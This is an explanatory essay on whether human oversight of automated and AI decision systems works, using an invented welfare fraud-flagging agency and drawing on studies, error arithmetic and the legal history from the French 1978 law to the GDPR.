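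A real system can fail on both counts. India has used its biometric identity scheme, Aadhaar, to check people's identity when they collect subsidised food, and people who failed the check could be refused it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the ration shop failed on tracking because the system didn't respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and on tracing because no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal. A shopkeeper was at the counter, but having a person present did not ensure meaningful oversight.

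Under the theory, a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things, for instance if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't operate within the laws of war and gets the unlawful attack she wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. People can also disagree about whether a system is under control because they disagree about whose reasons it should track. The finance ministry may want the fraud software to save money, while claimants want it to leave honest people alone.

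Kozlovski raises the further problem that the relevant reasons may not favour a single decision. A claimant might earn slightly too much in one month because she took extra shifts before an operation. Fairness to other claimants is a reason to stop her payment, and the hardship this would cause is a reason to continue it. If the rules leave room for discretion, two careful caseworkers could decide differently without either making a mistake. It is then unclear what the software should recommend to track the balance of reasons. If it recommends stopping the payment, it makes a discretionary choice look like one the rules settle. This seems a good reason to leave such cases to a person, even if the software handles clear cases perfectly, because somebody ought to make the choice and be able to explain it.

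### What the organisation has to provide

A capable and well-meaning caseworker can still fail to oversee an algorithm if her agency gives her no chance to do it properly. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the classification, but often couldn't use it in practice. The EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

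The EDPS recommends organisational measures that include good working conditions, such as stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, as well as measures specific to oversight. Operators need enough time, and the amount depends on the judgement they have to make. Checking that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether that person is breaking the law. Training should include examples of the system's failures, since exposure to failures has been found to reduce automation bias. Operators must also be able to override the system without fearing the consequences. When something goes wrong, the organisation should look for causes in workload, procedures and design before it blames the operator.

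Meaningful oversight depends on how much time the reviewer has. If the caseworker has 300 flags to review in a four-hour afternoon, she has 48 seconds for each. If she spends six minutes on each of the 30 that rest on old payroll data, including a call to the employer, she has one hour left for the other 270, or about 13 seconds each. Her choice may be sensible, but the agency can no longer claim that she examines every case. If each rejection also requires a ten-minute report, writing one takes as long as reviewing about twelve flags at 48 seconds each. She is therefore under pressure to confirm flags, although nobody has told her to.

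*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes to reduce this imbalance by requiring overseers to document their reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. The organisation would also audit a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. This is useful because organisations tend to scrutinise overrides, while a passive overseer makes all her mistakes by agreeing with the system. It only works if she has time to write the reasons. Otherwise she will probably paste in the same sentence each time.

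The most detailed account of the organisation's part comes from a seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that the organisation assigns it to particular people and trains them for it. They separate the task from its oversight, and divide oversight into at least three layers:

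- In real-time oversight, someone monitors individual outputs and can stop or change them before they do harm. This is the caseworker's job.
- In systemic oversight, someone looks at patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. At the agency, an analyst might notice that false flags doubled after an update.
- In compliance oversight, someone makes sure that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties, and can demand changes if it doesn't.

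The layers need to communicate. If the caseworker finds three false flags in a week caused by one employer's late reports, she can reject them. But unless she can also tell the analyst about the pattern, she or a colleague will have to reject the same kind of flag every month, and somebody will eventually miss one.

Gaube and colleagues also break the overseer's work into steps that can fail separately. To monitor the system, she must have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. A caseworker checking a payroll record might find the date missing from her screen, overlook it in small grey type, or misinterpret it because she doesn't know that this employer reports late. To intervene, she must be able and willing to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment, so an override button is little use if the payment run closed before she reached the file.

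The framework has a template in which an organisation writes down who oversees what, with what authority, based on which signals and how often. The template has been tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that each of the two formal overseers might leave the work to the other. An organisation chart would not have shown this risk, and having two overseers would have made the system look safer.

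People may not behave as a template describes, so the EDPS recommends external audits of the operators as well as the technology. It also describes a method from airport security, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert when real threats are rare and gives the organisation a record of their performance.

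People who only check flags lose skill, as Gaube and colleagues also warn, and better scheduling can't prevent this. An office that meets every condition today could fail in ten years with the same timetable and manual, unless the agency pays people to keep practising the work that the software normally does.

### Cases that divide the readings

The tests often agree. A caseworker with no authority, no information and no time fails nearly all of them. The following versions of the welfare agency show where they come apart:

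| Version of the agency | Power over each decision | Overseer's condition | Tracking and tracing | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caseworker must confirm every flag but has fifteen seconds for each | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| She has the same workload but stays late, unpaid, to investigate every flag | Pass | Pass, for now | Pass, for now | Fail |
| She has time, training and freedom to disagree, but thinks all claimants are cheats and confirms everything | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
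| Software checks each mismatch with the employer and stops payments by itself, and a director who understands its limits answers for it | Fail | No one reviews individual decisions | Pass | No reviewer to support |
| To save money, a minister orders payments stopped on weak evidence, and well-informed staff obey | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The caseworker who stays late shows why examining the overseer isn't enough. A test would show that she catches false flags, and the agency could truthfully report excellent results. But those results depend on her giving up her evenings. When she falls ill or leaves, her replacement will have fifteen seconds per flag. Inspecting the organisation would reveal this weakness before it harmed anyone.

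Good organisation makes good oversight possible but can't guarantee it. A caseworker who despises claimants would satisfy an inspector who looked at her training records, hours and formal authority. Her intentions would only show in what she did, for example if she confirmed flags that the agency had planted and knew to be wrong.

The agency that runs without a caseworker is harder to judge. Its decisions may be more accurate than those of the overworked office, and somebody is accountable for them, so a lawmaker who cares mainly about wrongful stoppages could reasonably prefer it. But a claimant with unusual circumstances can't explain them to anyone until after the payment has stopped. The law may still require a person for one of oversight's other purposes.

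Which test to use therefore depends on the purpose of the oversight. A person who is there to slow down a dangerous process needs little more than power over the outcome, because the delay helps even if she understands little. She must meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions if she is there to correct errors, or if the agency is to both hold her responsible and rely on her. Tracking and tracing suit systems that work too fast or on too large a scale for anyone to review each output. Gaube and colleagues expect real-time oversight to be infeasible for some systems of many interacting AI agents, which may need limits that people set in advance. The organisational conditions serve any of these purposes by ensuring that oversight continues after the people doing it leave.

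None of the tests works very well when the purpose of oversight is respect. The caseworker could have full power, excellent information and the best intentions, and decide correctly from the file, without ever speaking to the man whose income is at stake. An agency that employs her out of respect for claimants would also need to ensure that she hears them and that they know she can change the decision.

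The four conditions seem to define success best for the caseworker reviewing fraud flags, because her main job is to correct errors. A regulator can best start with the organisational conditions, since workload and authority are much easier to inspect than knowledge and motives. Tracking and tracing are most useful earlier, when the agency is deciding whether a caseworker is the right safeguard.

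### The charge of humanwashing

Most organisations that advertise human oversight don't say which of these tests they pass. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this with greenwashing, in which a company uses environmental language to make a product look better than it is. An organisation humanwashes when it mentions a "human in the loop" to reassure people without disclosing what that person does or whether their involvement makes a difference.

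Wilson and colleagues object partly to the word "loop". In early work on remotely controlled machines, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine, and a person could join this loop. A decision about a loan or a benefit usually has no such loop, because information comes in from many places and the decision goes out to someone else. Wilson and colleagues argue that the metaphor makes a complicated arrangement sound simple and hides the details that matter. It also blurs the difference between receiving information and having control, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" about a project normally means informing them without expecting them to act.

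The criticism of the metaphor is fair, but changing the word wouldn't help much, because a company could just as easily advertise "meaningful oversight" or "expert review" without explaining either. The questions Wilson and colleagues ask about any such claim are more important: who is involved and when, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any meaningful effect. They also propose surveying the people who do this work to find out how often they override the system or go along with it.

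The agency could answer by publishing much more detail than "a caseworker reviews every flag". It might report that in October its caseworkers reviewed 2,000 flags, spent a median of eleven minutes on each, and rejected 240. They could see the date of every payroll record and phone employers, and payments continued until they had decided. The agency had also planted 50 flags it knew were wrong, and the caseworkers rejected 38 of them.

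The caseworkers caught 38 of the 50 planted errors, which shows that they can recognise at least some kinds of mistake, but they missed about a quarter. The 240 rejections show little by themselves. The agency should also publish how many correct flags the caseworkers rejected, and it should let someone outside the agency choose the planted errors, since it could otherwise pick ones that are easy to spot.

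Wilson and colleagues suspect humanwashing wherever a person takes part in a decision without evidently affecting it. That is a good rule when an organisation presents the person as a safeguard against error, but it would be unfair to an agency that openly employed someone only to explain the software's decisions.

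## Do overseers catch the errors they are there to catch?

An overseer can add errors as well as remove them, as Huq warned about appeals against automated decisions. Suppose the welfare agency's software decides to stop 1,000 payments and is wrong about 100 of them. The caseworker corrects 40 of those errors, but she also overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions, perhaps because some claimants who had hidden their income sounded honest on the phone. That leaves 60 of the software's errors and 45 of her own, for a total of 105 instead of 100. If the agency reported only the 40 corrections, her review would appear to have reduced errors.

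### When a second look improves accuracy

Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its right decisions that she overturns. Out of N decisions, she removes h·e·N errors and adds f·(1−e)·N. Her review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

h·e > f·(1−e)

In the example, h·e is 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 and f·(1−e) is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so she narrowly fails to meet the condition. The condition assumes that each decision has only two possible outcomes, so overturning a wrong decision always produces a right one.

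Dividing both sides by f·e gives h/f > (1−e)/e, and the right-hand side grows quickly as the system improves. Suppose the same caseworker, with h at 40% and f at 5%, reviews 1,000 decisions by worse or better software:

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review | h/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 4 |
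| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 | 9 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 | 49 |

Her own ratio is 8, so she helps a lot with poor software but triples the number of errors with very good software. In practice h and f would probably change too. She might overturn fewer decisions once she saw how good the software was, which would lower f. But the errors that remain in a good system may be the hardest to spot, which would lower h.

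The condition changes if some errors do more harm than others. If correcting a wrong decision prevents harm A and overturning a right one causes harm B, the review prevents more harm than it causes when h·e·A > f·(1−e)·B. With the software that is wrong 10% of the time, this means 40A > 45B. The caseworker's review is then worthwhile if taking an honest person's income is more than 1.125 times as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled to it, which most people would probably accept. With the software that is wrong 2% of the time, taking the income would have to be more than six times as bad.

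### Ability to spot errors and readiness to intervene

A caseworker could raise h by rejecting more of the software's decisions, but that would also raise f. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate two factors that determine these rates. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can detect errors, and response bias is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that check other models' work. It describes sensitivity as how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the response criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them.

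The theory usually assumes that the overseer's suspicion varies from case to case along a bell curve, with one curve for right decisions and another, further along, for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations. For the caseworker with h at 40% and f at 5%, the distance is about 1.4. The table shows how she would do on the same 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, if either her readiness to intervene or her sensitivity changed:

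| Overseer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity, intervenes readily | 70% | 19% | 201 |
| The original caseworker | 40% | 5% | 105 |
| Same sensitivity, intervenes rarely | 18% | 1% | 91 |
| Higher sensitivity (2.5), overturns as many right decisions as the original | 80% | 5% | 65 |

The overseer who corrects 70% of the errors would look the most vigilant, but she doubles the total number of errors. The total falls under the one who corrects only 18%, although she might look like a rubber stamp. With a sensitivity of 1.4, no threshold for overriding decisions would bring the total much below 91. A large improvement requires making wrong decisions easier to tell from right ones, for example by letting the overseer phone the employer.

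Warning the caseworker not to trust the software, as a remedy for automation bias, may only make her more willing to reject its decisions, without helping her tell which ones are wrong. A manager who penalises overrides would make her less willing to reject them, also without changing her ability to spot errors. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as signal detection.

People who work with automated aids can rely on them too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their decision threshold in the direction of the aid's diagnosis, but by less than they should. If the welfare software is usually right, the caseworker should demand stronger evidence before she overrules it. She may raise her standard too little and still overrule the software too often.

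Langer and colleagues extend the account to unfair outputs, which are harder to count because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. For instance, rejecting the recruitment shortlist of four men and three women would be a correction under the provider's 80% standard but a false alarm under a standard that allows for such small numbers.

### Green's review of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares what policies expect of overseers with what research shows they can do. It covers 41 policy documents from around the world, which take three approaches: 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful". The policies often appeal to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects either.

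Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies call for. Some of his evidence shows people deferring too much to automated systems. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Studies of aviation and similar fields found that automation bias persisted even when people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system.

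Judges in the United States have the opposite problem and regularly depart from algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk. In several places they often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. These judges had the authority to disagree with the algorithm, which is usually a main condition for meaningful oversight, but much of their disagreement did harm.

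Explanations did not reliably help either. In some of the experiments Green cites, they led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong.

Some regulators have suggested counting a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. Green objects that policymakers who distrust an algorithm enough to want many overrides should improve it or stop using it. The arithmetic supports his objection when a system is accurate. If software gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a manager expects the caseworker to overturn 100, at least 80 of those overrides must be mistakes.

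Green's other main criticism is that a promise of oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. It didn't resolve them, but still allowed judges to consult the tool when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a tool can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

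Detroit's police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, almost any review would improve accuracy. But if officers rejected 70% of the wrong matches, they would still accept 288 wrong ones for every 1,000 matches the system made. Green thinks no form of oversight could justify the system.

Green's review gives strong reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't establish that oversight always fails. He cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence also predates today's language models and AI agents, and much of it concerns risk scores, facial recognition matches and older automated aids.

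### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay.

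The researchers used the results to train two versions of an AI system for each scenario. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" version used neither. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair version's recommendations, and a third saw the generic version's. Participants earned more if the person they hired was good at sums or the person they lent to repaid more.

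Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed both systems about equally, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. In signal detection terms, they were very ready to disagree but did not distinguish the discriminatory system from the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

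The experiment is less clear as a test of whether overseers prevent discrimination, because nobody had asked the professionals to do that. The researchers paid them for choosing productive applicants, and the generic system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85%). These figures may be too high, since the researchers had no separate data to test the systems on. A professional who followed the generic system may have been doing what the researchers paid for.

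However, real employers create similar incentives. The thirteen professionals who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving overseers guidance on when to override the AI and data on their own biases, and monitoring the combined results of people and AI.

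In the first of three Dutch experiments by the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 605 people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some of them that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. They could still have relied too much on both, so the result doesn't show that they reviewed the predictions well.

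The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no special deference to the algorithm, but this time no selective adherence either. The Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, how well overseers perform may depend on recent news, and could get worse as the memory fades.

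Dutch police officers were selective in a more general way, trusting and following a system's recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found this in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), which tested a realistic mock system for predictive policing. Explanations had no effect on the officers' trust. Such officers can correct a recommendation that is plainly at odds with good judgement, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake they would have made themselves. For the same reason, a caseworker who already suspects people with irregular work histories is a weak check on software that flags such people too often.

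These experiments predate the current generation of AI. The Joint Research Centre did its fieldwork in 2023 with random forests, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. The professionals saw grades and a recommendation, but no fluent written argument.

### Overseeing language models and agents

Two things can make it harder for an overseer to catch an AI system's errors. Language models write arguments and code that look convincing even when they are wrong, and AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may make an early error that is no longer visible in the final result.

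*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tests this in programming. In a preliminary study with 12 people, participants accepted plausible outputs without evaluating them thoroughly, and realised this only afterwards. In the study that followed, 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a silent defect. The study recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt.

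Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it, and many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. Suppose an agent writes code that calculates a claimant's average monthly income by always dividing by twelve. Testing it on someone who worked all year would show nothing wrong, so the reviewer has to think of testing it on someone who started work in September.

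A clearer display may not be enough to make overseers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which includes work done at Microsoft Research, reports three user studies of how people verify agents' work. With a standard display that lists every step, participants missed small but important errors. Focusing on the steps gave them useful context but could also lead them to rely on the agent too much. The researchers then designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

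Faster review still has value, since the same people could check more work. But the extra confidence is a problem because, if the agency asked its caseworkers whether a new screen helped, they might sincerely say yes while missing as many errors as before.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, describes workshops in which small groups of computer scientists and psychologists oversaw OpenAI's o4-mini as it graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops weren't designed to measure how many errors people caught, and o4-mini is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the study is better evidence of how people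 oversee AI than of current error rates.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended primarily on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agency that chose software by accuracy alone could therefore end up with the system that needs more human review.

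*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents' work as it happens, because reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. This would help if an overseer could stop a harmful action in time, but the studies of step-by-step displays suggest that she may still miss the error even when she watches the process.

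### When oversight has helped

The child welfare agency Green cites, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, and researchers found that staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. Staff also knew what the caller had said, which the algorithm did not take into account, so they had independent grounds for doubting a score.

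The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions other successes, such as people taking control when their autonomous car was heading into danger and users spotting factual errors by ChatGPT. But in an experiment by the article's authors, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

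Oversight seems to work better when the overseer has evidence that doesn't come from the system and the error is visible in the individual case, as when a driver sees an obstacle or someone who knows the capital of Australia reads a wrong answer. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had neither advantage, because they saw the same applicant characteristics as the AI and had no feedback on whether their choices were good.

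Reviewers may also do better if they have fewer chances to overturn good decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a machine proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability that the correct one is among them. If the set contains one answer, the machine decides. If it contains several, a person chooses from them. On certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate than letting people choose freely. The method keeps people out of many cases in which they could only make the decision worse.

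It also reduces what the overseer can correct, because the machine's set may leave out the right answer even when the machine's confidence is high. An agency that introduced it for accuracy would need another way to protect claimants whose unusual circumstances lead the software to a wrong result.

Green also cites experiments that support having the reviewer decide before she sees the algorithm's output, an approach the Dutch data protection authority later suggested. This can improve the combined decisions, but it saves little labour because she still has to do the original task.

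### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm at all before it can cite a human overseer as a safeguard. He doesn't conclude from his review that governments should remove the human and let algorithms decide.

The agency would first consider whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. Green gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples that many scholars would ban. If the use is acceptable in principle, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has performed in rigorous and transparent tests, given the stakes:

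| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm only where research shows that it helps | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then test the professionals who would use the system. If the results were good enough, the agency would publish its case for the public or an elected body to approve. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would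 keep tracking overrides, for instance to see whether they disadvantaged one racial group.

Most of the policies Green reviewed would let the welfare agency use its software because a caseworker checks it. His proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would need evidence that her checks work. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly recommends that nobody rely on oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

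The burden would be heavy for a small agency, and a vendor with a financial interest in the result might design an easy test. Another risk is comparing oversight with an ideal that doesn't exist. If the caseworker catches only 40% of errors but wrongly overturns almost nothing, she may still be much better than no check at all. Green's standard allows for this, since he asks whether the caseworker and software together improve decisions. But he would also want to compare them with caseworkers who have no software, because keeping the old process is usually an option.

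Good test results would not resolve all of his concerns either. An overseer who corrected every error in a surveillance system would make the surveillance more accurate, and could make an unjust system harder to oppose.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can measure h and f, which an agency often can't. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most empirical work on oversight uses artificial verification tasks, and that research has become disconnected from how people oversee AI in their jobs.

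An hour-long experiment can't show what happens after a caseworker has confirmed flags for two years. She may have become bored or lost some of her skill. She may also have learned where the software fails, which could make her much better than a newcomer at catching its errors. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms changed over time, so even a careful test before adoption can go out of date.

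Errors are also often more common in experiments than at work, because researchers need enough of them to measure. If a quarter of the outputs in a test are wrong, an overseer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs does more good than harm, since h·e is 0.10 and f·(1−e) is about 0.04. If only 2% of outputs are wrong at work, she would do more harm than good at the same rates. Those rates might also change, since people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

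Studies leave out parts of the job, which could make overseers look worse than they are. A participant usually can't call an employer, ask a colleague or return to a file the next morning, and she doesn't have to worry that a real person may lose a month's rent. But she also has no manager who wants the queue cleared by five o'clock, which could make overseers look better than they are. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre found its study's task relevant to their work, but they questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the way the AI presented its advice.

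Studies in real workplaces avoid many of these problems, but researchers often can't tell which decisions were correct. When the caseworker rejects a flag, the agency closes the file and may never learn whether the claimant was cheating. When she confirms one, an innocent claimant may not appeal. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, suggest measuring long-term outcomes as well as the errors people detect and override, and combining quantitative and qualitative research.

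An agency could get some of the missing answers by sending a random sample of finished cases to experienced investigators who don't know what the caseworker decided. In the invented example, the caseworker overturned 85 of the 1,000 decisions and let 915 stand. If investigators reopened all 85 and a random 200 of the 915, they should find that 40 of her corrections were right and that about 13 of the 200 claimants had wrongly lost their payments. That rate implies about 60 missed errors among all 915. The agency could then estimate that she catches 40 of every 100 errors, but it would have to pay for 285 investigations.

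## Does the requirement reflect distrust of automation?

Lawmakers who make the welfare agency put a caseworker between its software and its claimants may distrust the software. They may also distrust the caseworker, who could confirm whatever appears on her screen, or the agency, which could use the software to cut spending at claimants' expense. Each suspicion calls for a different rule, and better software would not ease them all equally:

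| Object of distrust | What lawmakers fear | A rule that fits the fear | If the software becomes more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | It makes mistakes or can't take account of what matters | A person must approve its decisions | The fear has less basis |
| The caseworker | She defers to the software | Training, lighter workloads, tests of reviewers | She may check even less |
| The agency | It uses the software to pay out less or to avoid explaining itself | Rights to reasons and appeal, outside audits | Little changes |

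The word "distrust" means something slightly different in each row. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate among philosophers about whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely on it. Someone can feel betrayed by a friend who breaks a promise, but it makes little sense to feel betrayed by a car. On the view that people can only rely on machines, distrusting the software just means doubting that it works, whereas distrusting the caseworker or the agency can also mean doubting their motives.

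The suspicions are also connected. Anyone who worries about a caseworker's deference to the software must think the software is at least sometimes wrong, because always agreeing with software that never made a mistake would cause no wrongful stoppages. The historical record is still informative, because lawmakers and their advisers often wrote down which of these problems they had in mind.

### The French law of 1978

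Article 22 of the GDPR goes back to a French law of 1978, which followed a public outcry about government files. A project called SAFARI would have given everyone in France a single identifier across all public files, letting officials link their school, military, medical, tax and employment records. Vitalis recalls in *Informatique et liberté* the fear of an all-powerful administration with a universal computer, watching everyone like Big Brother in Orwell's *1984*. In 1974 the Prime Minister forbade new links between government files without his permission, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards.

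The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's freedom, but thought the risks serious enough to act early. The first risk on its list was the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. The commission agreed that computers rarely malfunctioned, but said that the data could be wrong or the reasoning biased, and that a computer could not be surprised. Its results would still carry authority, and the people who had used it would usually have an interest in invoking that authority.

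This fear is largely about organisations. If the welfare agency tells the man with the odd payroll record that "the system shows" he has a job, it uses the computer's reputation to end an argument it might otherwise lose. The Commission informatique et libertés therefore wanted people to be able to dispute the "truths" that came out of computers, and wanted organisations to keep the data and the reasoning so that others could check them.

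It also warned of a transfer of power to specialists. Governments were starting to use computer models to plan transport and new towns. The official in charge usually couldn't analyse such a model, and had only common sense with which to question its impressive mass of figures. If the specialists had built the model to favour certain options without the official's knowledge, this transfer could become an abuse of power. The modern equivalent might be a software provider whose choice of threshold determines how many claimants an agency investigates.

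The commission did have some distrust of computers themselves. It held that some nuances of feeling and morality would always be foreign to them, however sophisticated they became. It thought computers would be useful if people used them to prepare decisions and then really exercised their own judgement, but that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a computer would be an abdication.

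It was hardly hostile to the technology, though. It aimed to master computing without paralysing it, and noted that computers could detect the administration's errors as well as the public's fraud. The two main threats it named, heavier social control and greater inequality, might well get worse with more accurate computers.

The French parliament adopted the law in December 1977. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), has two different rules for decisions that assess someone's behaviour:

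- A court decision may not have as its basis automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality.
- An administrative or private decision may not have such processing as its *sole* basis.

Today's threshold comes from the rule for administrative and private decisions, under which a decision is lawful if a person takes a real part in it. The rule for courts is stricter. As worded, it bars a judge from basing a sentence on a personality profile, even after careful thought. That appears to rule out the kind of reoffending score that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed in *State v. Loomis*, at least where the score forms part of the basis for the sentence.

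The rule for courts is probably the best evidence in the French law that lawmakers distrusted the machine, since it applies even when a human makes the decision. But it is also consistent with a fear that even judges would give a computer's profile too much weight. The rule has lasted: *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which a committee of the National Assembly adopted, restated both rules in modern terms and again used "sole" only for decisions outside the courts.

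The next article of the 1978 law gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. This right is aimed at the organisation, and it would be just as useful if a clerk had produced the results by hand.

### The Commission's reasons in 1990 and 1992

Very few countries had copied the French rule when the European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990) proposed data protection rules for the whole European Community. The draft included a right concerning automated decisions, which became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if it was based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality, such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance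 at work.

The Commission's reasons changed between its first draft and its second, and *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes both. In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that mattered to them. It feared that "powerful public and private institutions" would decide solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow", and that the person would lose any capacity to influence their decisions. This concern does not depend on the machine being wrong, because a claimant could be just as powerless against an agency whose data shadow of him was perfectly accurate.

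In 1992 the Commission warned that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", which may lead a human decision-maker to give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias almost thirty years before the first draft of the AI Act. The word "apparently" implies some doubt about the machine, but the Commission was describing a failure by the official.

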